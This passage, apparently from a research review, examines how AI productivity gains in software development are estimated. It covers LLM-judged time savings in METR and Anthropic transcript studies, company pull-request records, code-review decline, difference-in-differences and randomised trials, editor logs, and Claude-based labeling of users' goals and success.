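Deng calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on a person's productivity gain, meaning that the true gain is probably lower but the method doesn't guarantee it. The simplest reason is that people don't spend all day with a coding agent. Suppose a researcher spends four hours coding with Claude Code at a factor of 4, and four hours in meetings, where AI makes no difference. The day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI, so the gain over the whole day is

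> (4 × 4 + 4 × 1) / 8 = 2.5

The gain over the day can also be higher than the coding factor. If the researcher replaced two hours of meetings with writing in a chatbot, at a factor of 10, the gain over the day would be (16 + 20 + 2) / 8 = 4.75. Deng thinks this is unlikely for the staff in the study.

The judge's estimate also assumes a generic experienced engineer. People tend to specialise and are faster at their own kind of work, so the estimate may overstate the time they save on it. This is less of a concern when they use agents outside their specialism. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on AI, respondents described much of their agent use as work in unfamiliar code or technologies. Without an agent, they might have been slower at such work than the assumed engineer. The study also points to the time people spend dealing with their colleagues'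 AI-generated material, and one person's transcripts leave that time out.

The judge can mistake failures for successes because it tends to count a task as successful if the user quits without complaining, and it reads each transcript separately. If an agent fails at a two-hour job and the user then succeeds in a new session, the judge may credit the agent with four hours of work instead of two. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions from real users, found that only 59.4% of the code agents wrote survived into the users' commits, the versions they saved to the project. Some of the rest was early drafts that the agent itself replaced, so not all of it was failed work. But people can also delete code after a session ends, and the transcript wouldn't show it.

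Deng also asked several METR staff how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's work. All of their answers were below the judge's central estimate, and most were below its 90% confidence interval. This gap is striking because developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them. However, METR's staff may be unusually cautious, a caveat that also applies to METR's survey.

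### Tasks that people do only because of AI

Task substitution, a change in which tasks people choose to do, is harder to correct for. Of the eight pull requests that one staff member assessed for Deng, 3.5 were work the person would not have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. Kwa (2026) gives examples from METR, including building a tool to draw the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

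The time savings factor counts such work as the hours it would have taken by hand. In its survey report, METR considers an academic who starts spending four hours of a working week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. In a 40-hour week, the website counts as 120 hours and the other 36 hours are unchanged, so the academic appears to work (36 + 120) / 40 = 3.9 times as fast.

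The gain in the value of the week's work has to be estimated separately. The academic never built websites when one took 120 hours, which suggests that the site is worth less than 120 hours of ordinary work. Choosing to spend four hours on it suggests that it is worth at least four. The week's work is therefore worth between 1 and 3.9 times as much as before, and the transcript can't narrow that range.

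The same reasoning lies behind METR's rule that uplift in value falls between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, also give the rule in hours. Suppose AI cuts the time for one kind of task from t₀ to t₁, and a person who did x₀ of these tasks before now does x₁. If the person divides their time sensibly, and value is measured in hours, then

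> (t₀ − t₁) × x₀ ≤ gain in value ≤ (t₀ − t₁) × x₁

For the website, x₀ is 0 and x₁ is 1, so the gain is between 0 and 116 hours. Transcripts contain only the tasks people do now that they have AI, so they supply the upper bound. Cunningham and Whitfill show that, for tasks people never did before, this bound can overstate the true gain by an arbitrarily large factor. One of them, for example, builds personal apps with Claude Code that would each once have taken months. He hadn't been building any before, which suggests they were not worth much to him.

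Kwa suggests a way to put a limit on the overstatement. AI makes most METR staff less than 25 times as fast at writing barely useful code, and they choose to spend time on it. Code of this kind that would take an hour to write by hand should therefore be worth at least 1/25 of an hour of their ordinary work. This minimum is very low, and it assumes that people choose tasks for their value. Kwa points out that they may also write code with AI because it is fun.

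### Anthropic's estimate from Claude conversations

Deng took the time savings factor from an earlier study that applied it to a much wider range of work. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sampled 100,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chatbot, and had Claude estimate how long a competent professional would need for each task. The average was about 90 minutes. Claude also estimated that AI cut the time for these tasks by about 80%, a factor of 5.

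The savings ranged from 20% for checking diagnostic images to about 95% for compiling information from reports. In one of the more extreme examples, Claude estimated that users took 11 minutes to finish curriculum planning that would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours.

METR used the times at which people typed to measure how long they took with AI, but in Anthropic's study Claude had to guess this time too. The prompt told Claude to allow for time spent reading, thinking and carrying out suggestions elsewhere, but a conversation doesn't show most of that time. If someone gets a draft contract in ten minutes and then spends an hour correcting it in a word processor, Claude has to infer the extra hour and may miss it. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't account for this extra work and so probably overstates the savings. It lists earlier randomised trials with savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%,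 and one in which AI slowed people down, though these covered other tasks and mostly older models.

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of unaided time on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. The developers had a large advantage because Claude saw only each task's title and description. Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and it tended to overestimate overall. Overestimating unaided time inflates the estimated saving, which would be 60% instead of 80% if the average unaided time were 45 minutes instead of 90. Rewording the prompt changed the estimates little, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 between versions, but this shows only that Claude is consistent, not that its estimates are accurate.

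Anthropic projected from these figures that the AI models of the time could raise American labour productivity by 1.8% a year over a decade if everyone adopted them. In METR's summary of the calculation, people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and each task becomes five times as fast. The total gain is then roughly 0.11 × ln 5, or a little under 18%.

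METR objects that the 11% refers to broad categories of work, while the factor of 5 comes from the particular requests people bring to Claude. "Preparing memos" is one such category. Claude may be five times as fast at turning source material into a memo, but little help with a memo that depends on a week of conversations with colleagues. People may then write more of the memos Claude is good at. Every conversation could show a large time saving even if the total time they spend on memos stayed the same and the value of their work hardly changed.

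### METR's study of 250,000 conversations

METR has since applied the method to far more people through a 2026 pilot in which Anthropic let outside researchers ask Claude questions about users' conversations without seeing the conversations themselves. METR studied about 250,000 Claude Code conversations from April and May. According to early results that Anthropic reported in August, newer models save users significantly more time than older ones. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

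Anthropic's summary gives no figure for either result, and METR's *Notes*, the page where it lists its shorter research, still had no full write-up in late November 2026. The sample is large, but according to Anthropic's appendix on the pilot, it included no Team, Enterprise or API customers, so it probably misses many programmers who use Claude Code through an employer's account.

Comparing two models cancels out the judge's error if it inflates both estimates of unaided time by the same proportion. For example, if the judge doubles every estimate, it reports factors of 4 for the old model and 6 for the new one instead of the true 2 and 3, but the new model is 1.5 times as fast either way. Task substitution doesn't cancel out, because people may give a better model bigger jobs that they would never have done by hand. The new model's factor would then rise faster than its value to them. METR's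 later pilot avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task.

### Transcripts and trials as bounds

Some of the work missing from METR's second trial is the kind that is common in the transcripts. Developers withheld tasks that they particularly wanted to do with AI, so the trial probably understates the time saved. People give a coding agent the tasks that suit it, so transcripts probably overstate the gain across all their work. These biases suggest, but don't establish, that the true speed-up is above the trial's estimates of 1.04 and 1.2 times and below the transcripts' estimates of 1.5 to 13 times.

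The trial's lower bound and the transcripts' upper bound can't be combined into one range, because the two studies cover different people, tasks and dates. The trial followed open-source developers from August 2025, and the transcripts come from seven METR employees in January 2026. If AI made the open-source developers 1.5 times as productive and METR's staff 1.1 times, the trial's figure of 1.2 would be a correct lower bound for the developers but higher than the true gain for METR's staff. Either bound could also be wrong for its own group, because of sampling error in the trial and the judge's mistakes in the transcript study. Even if both bounds held for the same people, a range from 1.04 to 13 would be too wide to settle most practical questions.

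The two methods would be more useful if researchers applied them to the same developers. Deng proposes testing the time savings factor against a randomised trial, which would show how far the judge's figures are from measured ones. Transcripts could also supply some of what the trial is missing. Suppose developers withhold 20% of their tasks and do them with AI outside the trial, where a judge estimates a factor of 5, or a saving of 80%. If the saving on the submitted tasks is 6%, as in the pooled results of METR's second trial, the average saving across all tasks is

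> 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 80% ≈ 21%

If the judge's estimates of unaided times are twice the true times, the saving on withheld tasks is 60% and the average saving falls only to about 17%. The share of tasks withheld affects the average more. METR's trial didn't establish that share, but developers could count the tasks they hold back. The result would still measure only time saved, not value.

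## Company and repository data on developers' output

Software companies' systems already record who wrote each pull request, who reviewed it and whether anyone later undid it, so researchers can measure output without timing developers or asking a language model how long the work would have taken. Developers in such a study also keep doing all their usual tasks, including the kind that developers withheld from METR's trials. But counts of finished work may not measure anything valuable, and they don't show what developers would have produced without AI.

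### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity through AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (those that became part of a project) per engineer per month. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

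The average active developer's output doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Staff turnover does not explain the rise, because the 246 developers active in both periods increased their output by slightly more than the average. Spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

The target makes these figures harder to interpret. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An engineer who needs more pull requests can split one change into three or make trivial updates. He and colleagues looked for signs of both. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting would have made it smaller. Bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall, and routine maintenance increased at about the average rate. Developers were active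 on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

These checks make crude gaming unlikely, but longer pull requests may only contain wordier code, since AI tools often write more lines than a person would. He and his colleagues also point out that output rose little when the email was sent, whereas a response to pressure should have appeared quickly and among everyone. This argument is weakened by the fact that pressure can build as a deadline approaches. Much of the increase came in early 2026, among all developers at once, a few months before the twelve-month deadline. New models and automated reviewers were arriving in the same period, so these records can't be used to separate their effects from the effect of pressure.

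### What happened to code review

The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include written comments. The share of pull requests on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at about half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

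A silent approval, like a user's approval of an agent's request, may follow a careful reading or none at all. A written comment is better evidence that someone read at least part of the code, so the fall from 39% to 21% is more worrying than the rise in silent approvals, though neither figure measures the share of errors that reviewers catch.

He and colleagues used reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, to look for damage. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and fewer people were now reading the code. The company's records also left out customer-facing failures and the cost of maintaining the new code.

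Human review had declined both for pull requests that the company had labeled as AI-written and for the rest. For the same author in the same month, the two kinds were about equally likely to get a human review, so comparing them would have missed the decline.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in the code repositories of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and reviewed AI-written ones less often, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that it came from a few prolific people whose work gets little review. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automation, the review rate fell below 30%. But this group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before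 the study's methods detected any AI use, so much of the difference between these people and everyone else existed before they had agents.

### From written code to used software

In setting its target, the company used merged pull requests as a proxy for productivity. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of software production to test how closely such proxies track one another. They combined Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools with the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for hosting code. Their estimates cover three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request.

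The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

A manager would report a gain of 180% from the technology if they counted commits, but 30% if they counted releases.

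Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by bottlenecks. Code becomes useful software only after someone has reviewed it, combined it with other changes and decided to publish it, and AI had sped up these later steps much less. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with further effort, most of it human. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and effort at the next stage stays the same, then output at the next stage grows by a factor of

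> [θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3)

Here θ is the percentage rise in the next stage's output when the earlier stage's output rises by 1%, and the exponent −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21% and the output of the stage after that by only 9%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by no more than 26%.

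The bottleneck explanation is plausible and fits well with the overloaded reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied. But Demirer and colleagues chose the elasticity to match the pattern they had found, so the match does not confirm the explanation. Their model also holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but a company can give those stages to AI too, as the company in He and colleagues' study did with review. Its count of merged pull requests would have risen whether the automated reviewers were as careful as the people they replaced or much less careful.

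The 180% and the 30% are also less comparable than they look, because they cover different sets of tools and rather different groups of developers. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the research, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents cannot publish software themselves. The 30% therefore comes from the two earlier generations, which together raised commits by 140%. The analysis of releases also leaves out anyone who had published nothing in the weeks before adoption, since a percentage change needs a starting figure above zero. For Claude Code, that reduced the sample from 17,346 developers to 2,800.

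Averaging percentage changes can also overstate growth in total output. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. The study found larger percentage effects among less active developers, so total output on GitHub probably rose by less than the headline figures.

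Release counts are themselves a proxy for output and can miss gains. A team that publishes a new version every month will still publish twelve a year if each contains twice as many improvements. Demirer and colleagues therefore also tracked the number and use of new programs in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an open-source download site. The number of new programs had generally risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new programs in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, had not risen in any of the four.

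The extra programs may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. This part of the study also has no comparison group, so it can't rule out that use of new programs would have fallen without AI instead of staying level. Software that companies build for their own staff never appears in an app store, so the finding provides little evidence on whether AI helps a bank's internal developers.

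### Comparing adopters before and after

Selection was strong in the company that He and colleagues studied. Early adopters of AI had been nearly two standard deviations more productive than their coworkers before they began using it.

A method called difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels:

> estimated effect = change among adopters − change among the comparison group

Suppose one group of programmers averages 12 tasks a week without an AI assistant and their colleagues average 9. Some months after the first group adopts an assistant, it averages 14 and the other group averages 10. The adopters gained 2 tasks and their colleagues gained 1, so the estimated effect of the assistant is 1 task a week. The calculation removes the original gap of 3 tasks, whatever caused it.

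This works only under the assumption of parallel trends. Without the tool, adopters' output would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group's. In symbols, with Y(0) again standing for output without the tool,

> E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | adopters] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | comparison group]

The left-hand side is a counterfactual, so no data can confirm the assumption. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before adoption, and in He and colleagues' data they did. But this check can't detect a change that begins at the moment of adoption. A developer who starts an exciting project in March may install an AI tool that week and write more code all spring, even if the tool has no effect.

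A shared target creates a similar difficulty. He et al. argue that everyone at the company faced the same pressure, so comparing adopters with their coworkers cancels it out. That holds if the pressure affects both groups equally. But AI reduces the effort needed to produce an extra pull request, so the same pressure may lead adopters to submit more low-value pull requests than their coworkers.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used a difference-in-differences design to study the agent in Cursor, the code editor that most developers in METR's first trial used. According to Schulz's summary on Cursor's own website, *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Sarkar compared organisations that used Cursor before the agent's release with organisations that did not use Cursor during the study. After the agent became Cursor's default mode, merged pull requests rose by 39% relative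 to the comparison group's trend. The share of reverts did not change significantly.

LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that this result comes from 24 organisations using Cursor and eight that were not. With so few in the comparison group, one company's bad quarter could noticeably shift the estimate. Companies that chose Cursor early may also have been growing faster, or hiring people who were keen on AI. Organisations without Cursor may have been using another AI tool, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of having any agent.

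Sarkar's comparison is based on a single date, when the agent became the default. The study by He and colleagues had staggered adoption, in which people start at different times, so a developer who adopts in October can be compared with colleagues who haven't yet started. This helps separate the tool's effect from that of other events in the same month. But using earlier adopters as the comparison for later ones introduces an error. Suppose one developer adopts in January and writes 12 pull requests that month, then 14 in February as she gets better with the tool. A colleague adopts in February and goes from 10 pull requests in January to 12. His estimated gain relative to her is 2 − 2 = 0, although the tool gave him 2 extra pull requests.

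He and his colleagues therefore tried several methods, which gave quite different results. Their simplest model gives an average gain of 42% after adoption. The estimate falls to 22% after controlling for whatever affected all developers in a given month. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted give 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. By early 2026 few people at the company had not adopted, and their output was rising too.

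Their preferred estimate is that, by April 2026, AI had multiplied output by about 1.5. Output rises by roughly 12% when a developer starts using AI, and the rest of the gain, which is larger, grows with the amount of AI-written code the developer has accumulated. This larger part is less certain, because productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster whether or not it makes them more productive. They conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the increase shared by all developers was due to AI. Other methods give lower figures, so the true multiple could be below 1.5.

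Demirer and colleagues took their comparison developers from exactly one year earlier, to avoid comparing AI users with people who were secretly using AI. They required each comparison developer to have submitted a pull request on the matching date, because people tend to adopt tools during busy periods and a comparison with idle developers would exaggerate the effect. With this design, anything else that made developers' activity grow differently in the two years looks like an effect of AI. As a placebo test, they applied the same method to two coding tools that don't involve AI and found very small effects.

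### Random access inside firms

A company that chooses at random who gets a tool first does not need to assume parallel trends. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed field experiments at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access to an AI assistant that completes code. Across 4,867 developers, the assistant increased completed tasks by 26%.

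The companies ran the experiments as part of their normal business and measured output from their own records. Unlike METR's participants, the developers did not have to give up a familiar AI tool or list their tasks in advance. But developers who were given access could ignore the tool, and those who were not could sometimes get it another way. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues dropped one person who had started using Copilot before the experiment began.

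Removing everyone who ignored the offer would undo the randomisation, since the people left in that group would be the ones who wanted AI. Researchers instead keep everyone in the assigned groups and divide the difference in output by take-up, as before. When some people without access also get the tool, they divide by the difference in use between the groups:

> effect of using the tool = difference in output ÷ difference in the share using it

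If 60% of the developers with access use the assistant, 10% of the others use it anyway, and the group with access completes 5% more tasks, the effect of use is 5% ÷ (0.6 − 0.1) = 10%. This technique is called instrumental variables, with the random offer of access as the instrument. The result applies only to developers whose use depended on the offer, not to those who would have used the assistant without it or would never use it.

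Scaling up the difference also scales up its standard error, which in this example doubles along with the estimate. Cui and colleagues' estimate of 26% has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 46%, even with thousands of participants. The interval is wide because developers' output varies so much. Among the GitHub users that Demirer and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of weekly commits was around three times the average or more. At that level of variation, a simple comparison of two groups of 2,400 people each would have a standard error of nearly 9% of average output before any scaling.

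The figure also does not weight all developers equally. According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the assistant and gained more from it. Another risk in any experiment inside a firm is that the two groups work together. If developers with the assistant send more code to colleagues without it for review, those colleagues have less time for their own tasks. The measured gap then widens partly because the comparison group gets less done.

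A registry entry, Peng (2024), *The Effects of Generative AI on High Skilled Work*, lists pull requests, commits and builds (attempts to turn code into a working program) among the main outcomes. It gives dates of September 2022 to May 2023, but Peng did not file it until October 2024, so it can't show that the researchers chose these measures before seeing the results.

Cui and colleagues' experiments provide a test like LaLonde's of Demirer and colleagues' observational method, because both studies cover autocomplete tools from the same period. Demirer and colleagues estimate that autocomplete raised commits by 36%, which is above the experimental estimate of 26% but well within its interval. This is mildly reassuring, but the interval is so wide that the observational method could still be overstating the effect several times over. No similar experiment in these firms covers the agents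 behind the 180% figure.

### Editor logs and a survey

Most companies that study their usage logs did not assign access to the tool at random and do not know the date it arrived. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) used such data from JetBrains, which makes code editors. They analyzed about 152 million actions recorded on 800 devices from October 2022 to October 2024. Half the devices belonged to "AI users", who had used the JetBrains AI Assistant every month from April 2024, and half to people who had never used it.

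Typing increased by 587 characters a month on AI users' devices, compared with 75 on other devices. Deletions rose by 102 a month, compared with about 8. The developers chose their own tools, and Sergeyuk and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the differences. They think the groups probably also differed in motivation, experience and kinds of work.

Their selection rule may have produced part of the difference. AI users had to be active in each of the last seven months. Non-users had to be active only in the first and last months of the study, and the analysis recorded any idle month in between as zero. Choosing one group for its steady activity near the end makes its output more likely to appear to rise, even if the assistant has no effect.

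The "non-users" probably also included many people who used other AI tools, since the logs identified only JetBrains' assistant. Sergeyuk and colleagues also surveyed 62 developers who used AI for coding, and only 23 listed the JetBrains assistant among their tools. If the proportion were similar among AI users in general, the log rule could miss more than half of them.

This kind of misclassification usually makes a tool look less effective than it is. If a third of the supposed non-users are using AI, and it helps them as much as it helps everyone else, the measured effect is only two thirds of the true effect. He and colleagues found that about a third of their "never-adopters" had written at least one pull request that the company labeled as AI-written. When they counted these people as users and corrected other developers' start dates, their simplest estimate of the gain rose from 42%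 to 51%.

The survey and log data from JetBrains seem inconsistent. In the survey, 82% said AI had made them more productive, but about half noticed no change in how often they edited code or switched between tasks. In the logs, AI users deleted more code over time and returned to the editor from other windows more often. Sergeyuk and colleagues take this as a sign that AI changes people's habits without their noticing.

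Developers may misjudge their own habits, but the survey respondents were not the people in the logs. JetBrains invited 1,231 members of a research panel who had said they used AI tools, and 67 completed the survey. The survey and the logs also covered different things. A respondent asked about "context switching" may think of moving between projects, while the logs recorded every return from a browser window. Showing that developers misjudge their habits would require comparing the same people's answers and recorded actions, as METR did when it compared developers' estimates with their measured times.

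Some of the proxies are also ambiguous. Sergeyuk and colleagues measure code quality by the number of debugging sessions, in which a developer runs a program step by step to find a fault. These sessions became less frequent among developers who did not use AI and showed no clear trend among those who did. More debugging could mean that the code has more faults, or that its author is checking it more carefully. One developer they interviewed reported triple-checking anything AI had written. If the developer does this by reading the code on screen, none of the five actions the study counted would record it.

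## Inferring users' goals and success from Claude conversations

People have to write down at least part of what they want when they talk to an AI system, and editor logs and pull-request counts lack this information. A researcher can compare a request such as "fix the login bug" with what the AI did next. But people often leave out why they want something, and few come back to report how it turned out. With hundreds of thousands of conversations, there are too many to read, so researchers again rely on an LLM judge to infer these reasons and outcomes.

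### How Anthropic Insights works

Anthropic infers users' goals and success from conversations with a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. As Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains, researchers write a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. Some questions come with a list of possible answers or a numerical scale, and the tool counts the results. Claude answers open-ended questions in a sentence. The tool turns each sentence into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar sentences into clusters, which Claude names and describes.

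Suppose a researcher asks what users want help writing. Claude might answer "a letter disputing a parking fine" for one conversation and "an appeal against a speeding ticket" for another. Both would probably be grouped in a cluster with a name like "appeals against traffic penalties". The researcher would learn how many conversations the cluster contains and how the answers to the other questions vary within it, but would never see the letter or the appeal.

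To protect privacy, the tool drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts and merges some small ones, so it loses some of the rare events that logs are good at capturing. The clusters are also somewhat arbitrary. Running the tool twice on the same data produces different clusters, and each conversation goes into only one, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic therefore recommends using questions with a fixed set of answers to measure how common something is, and clusters to illustrate it.

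The same privacy rules mean that no researcher, even at Anthropic, can look up a conversation to see whether Claude labeled it correctly.

### Judged success and verified success

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applied this method to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. It covers only interactive sessions and excludes those run through other companies' code editors.

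Anthropic could check some of Claude's labels against telemetry, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions Claude labeled as creating or modifying code. Telemetry doesn't record whether users got what they wanted, so Anthropic built two measures of success from the transcripts. Judged success is Claude's opinion of whether the user fully or partly accomplished what they set out to do. Verified success requires Claude to judge the session successful and find at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a commit that matches the request, passing tests or explicit confirmation from the user.

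Claude also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Sessions with users rated intermediate or above reached at least partial success 91–92% of the time, but verified success only 28–33%. For novices, the figures were 77% and 15%.

The first pair of figures includes partial successes, so it doesn't show that Claude Code nearly always works. The second pair doesn't show that it usually fails, because the stricter measure requires evidence that many successful sessions would never produce. In about 14% of sessions, for example, people were planning a change or finding out how existing code worked. Such a session may leave no commit or test even if the user learns what they wanted to know.

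The evidence of success also depends on what users choose to tell Claude. Among sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above that of software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be better at directing an agent, but may also be more likely to tell Claude when they have what they asked for.

Even verified success doesn't show that anyone used the work. Code can pass a test that the agent wrote badly, a user can type "perfect, thanks" before opening the file, and a colleague can later reject the commit. A user may also end a session without comment and then run the finished script for a year. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe what happens to the code after a session.

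### Rating the user and the outcome from one transcript

The study's main finding is that sessions go better when users know more about the task. This pattern remained when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and when it separated users in software occupations from others. But Claude rates both the user and the outcome from the same transcript, so the two ratings may influence each other, and these adjustments wouldn't correct for that.

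Claude rates users' expertise by how precisely they give directions, what they ask it to verify, and whether they correct Claude more than Claude corrects them. A user who tells the agent to run the tests will therefore tend to look more expert. Passing tests also provide the hard evidence for verified success, so asking for tests can raise both ratings regardless of what the user knows about the subject. Claude may also judge a user's instructions to be clearer when it can see that they worked.

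A modest bias of this kind can produce a large gap in measured success rates. Suppose 100 experts and 100 novices have one session each, and half the sessions in each group succeed, so expertise makes no difference. The judge misclassifies a fifth of the successful novices as experts and a fifth of the unsuccessful experts as novices. The group rated as expert then contains 50 successful experts, 40 unsuccessful experts and 10 successful novices, for a success rate of 60%. The group rated as novice has a success rate of 40%.

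Some of the bias could instead weaken the correlation, because Claude may treat a user's pushback on its work as a sign of expertise in one rating and of failure in the other. Expertise probably helps, since people who know a subject are better at noticing a wrong answer, but the true gap could be much larger or smaller than the one Anthropic measured. Researchers could remove much of the problem by having Claude rate users from their opening message alone, before anything has gone right or wrong, or by asking users how well they know the subject.

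### Giving outside researchers access

Anthropic chose the questions for that study, but it let outside groups write their own in the pilot that produced METR's study of 250,000 conversations. The other two groups, the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford and the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations. These conversations came from people on Free, Pro and Max plans, so they left out employers' accounts, as METR's sample did.

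Anthropic could review the research for user privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that would help people break its usage policies. It otherwise had no say over the findings, and the research groups were free to publish results that embarrassed it. But Anthropic says it picked groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, and helped the groups phrase their questions. It also edited or removed 2% to 3% of the open-ended clusters in each study, mainly those describing ways around Claude's safeguards. Other researchers can repeat the analysis using the aggregate results Anthropic published, but they can't check the labels.

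The outside groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of chatbot conversations that they could read for themselves. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. For example, a question about what people do with the AI's writing might work for someone polishing a poem in the chat, but not for someone who takes a draft contract away to edit in a word processor. The outside groups could not refine their questions over weeks of repeated runs, as Anthropic's staff do, because each run on Claude data needed a new privacy review.

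The Stanford group's tests on WildChat were also small. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labeled ten conversations by hand for each question. Claude initially matched 56% of their labels, and they reworded the questions until it matched all of them. A judge that is right only 74% of the time would match ten out of ten about once in twenty attempts. The researchers had also adjusted the questions to fit those same ten conversations, so a perfect score is weak evidence that Claude would label new ones accurately.

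They then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread across the categories. Their measure was normalised entropy:

> H / log K

Here K is the number of categories and H is the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are spread more evenly. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if all labels are equally common. Four of the main questions scored between 0.75 and 0.80, so Claude was not giving nearly every conversation the same label. This doesn't show that the labels were correct, because a judge that chose labels at random would score 1.

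### Consequential work and who directs it

Shao and colleagues wanted to know whether people trust Claude with work that matters. They had Claude place each task in one of four tiers, based on how hard the task would be to undo, who would see the result and how much harm a mistake could do.

| Tier | Share of tasks | Example in Claude's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | 20% | Drafting personal notes |
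| Operational | 24% | Updating internal documentation |
| Consequential | 44% | A client email that needs careful wording |
| High stakes | 12% | A regulatory compliance filing |

The top two tiers make up 56% of tasks. Anthropic summarises this as over half of Claude conversations, but the percentages leave out the 34% of conversations in which Claude found no task with clear stakes. As a share of all conversations, the figure is

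> 0.66 × 56% ≈ 37%

People do bring important work to Claude, especially on legal and financial matters, where about 24% of conversations were high-stakes. But "consequential" covers much ordinary office work, and similar tasks can fall into different tiers. Two of Shao and colleagues' WildChat examples are coursework. A report on security alarms counts as operational, while a speech on the Rohingya crisis in Myanmar counts as consequential because it has an audience, concerns a sensitive political issue and could affect a grade, though it is not known whether the student ever gave it.

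The study's best-known result on human oversight is that people led the work in 72% of conversations, while in 18% the AI worked with little or no human input. Anthropic describes this as people usually directing and overseeing the work. But Claude was asked a narrower question, which defined "human leads, AI assists" as a task for which the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". A patient who describes her symptoms and follows Claude's advice gives Claude input it needs, but she doesn't oversee its medical reasoning. Conversations seeking personal medical guidance were among the least likely to count as AI-led, at 4.9%, compared with 58.7% for making slide presentations.

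Claude also classified what users did with its output. In every tier, the most common label was substantial adaptation. The share labeled "direct use", meaning that the user took the output unchanged, fell from 21% for ephemeral tasks to 13% for high-stakes ones. However, Claude was told to choose this label when a user appeared to take the output without follow-up questions or edits, so it might also have chosen it for someone who found the output useless and closed the window. High-stakes conversations were also nearly twice as long as ephemeral ones (12.4 turns against 6.5), so users had more opportunities to ask for changes that Claude could see.

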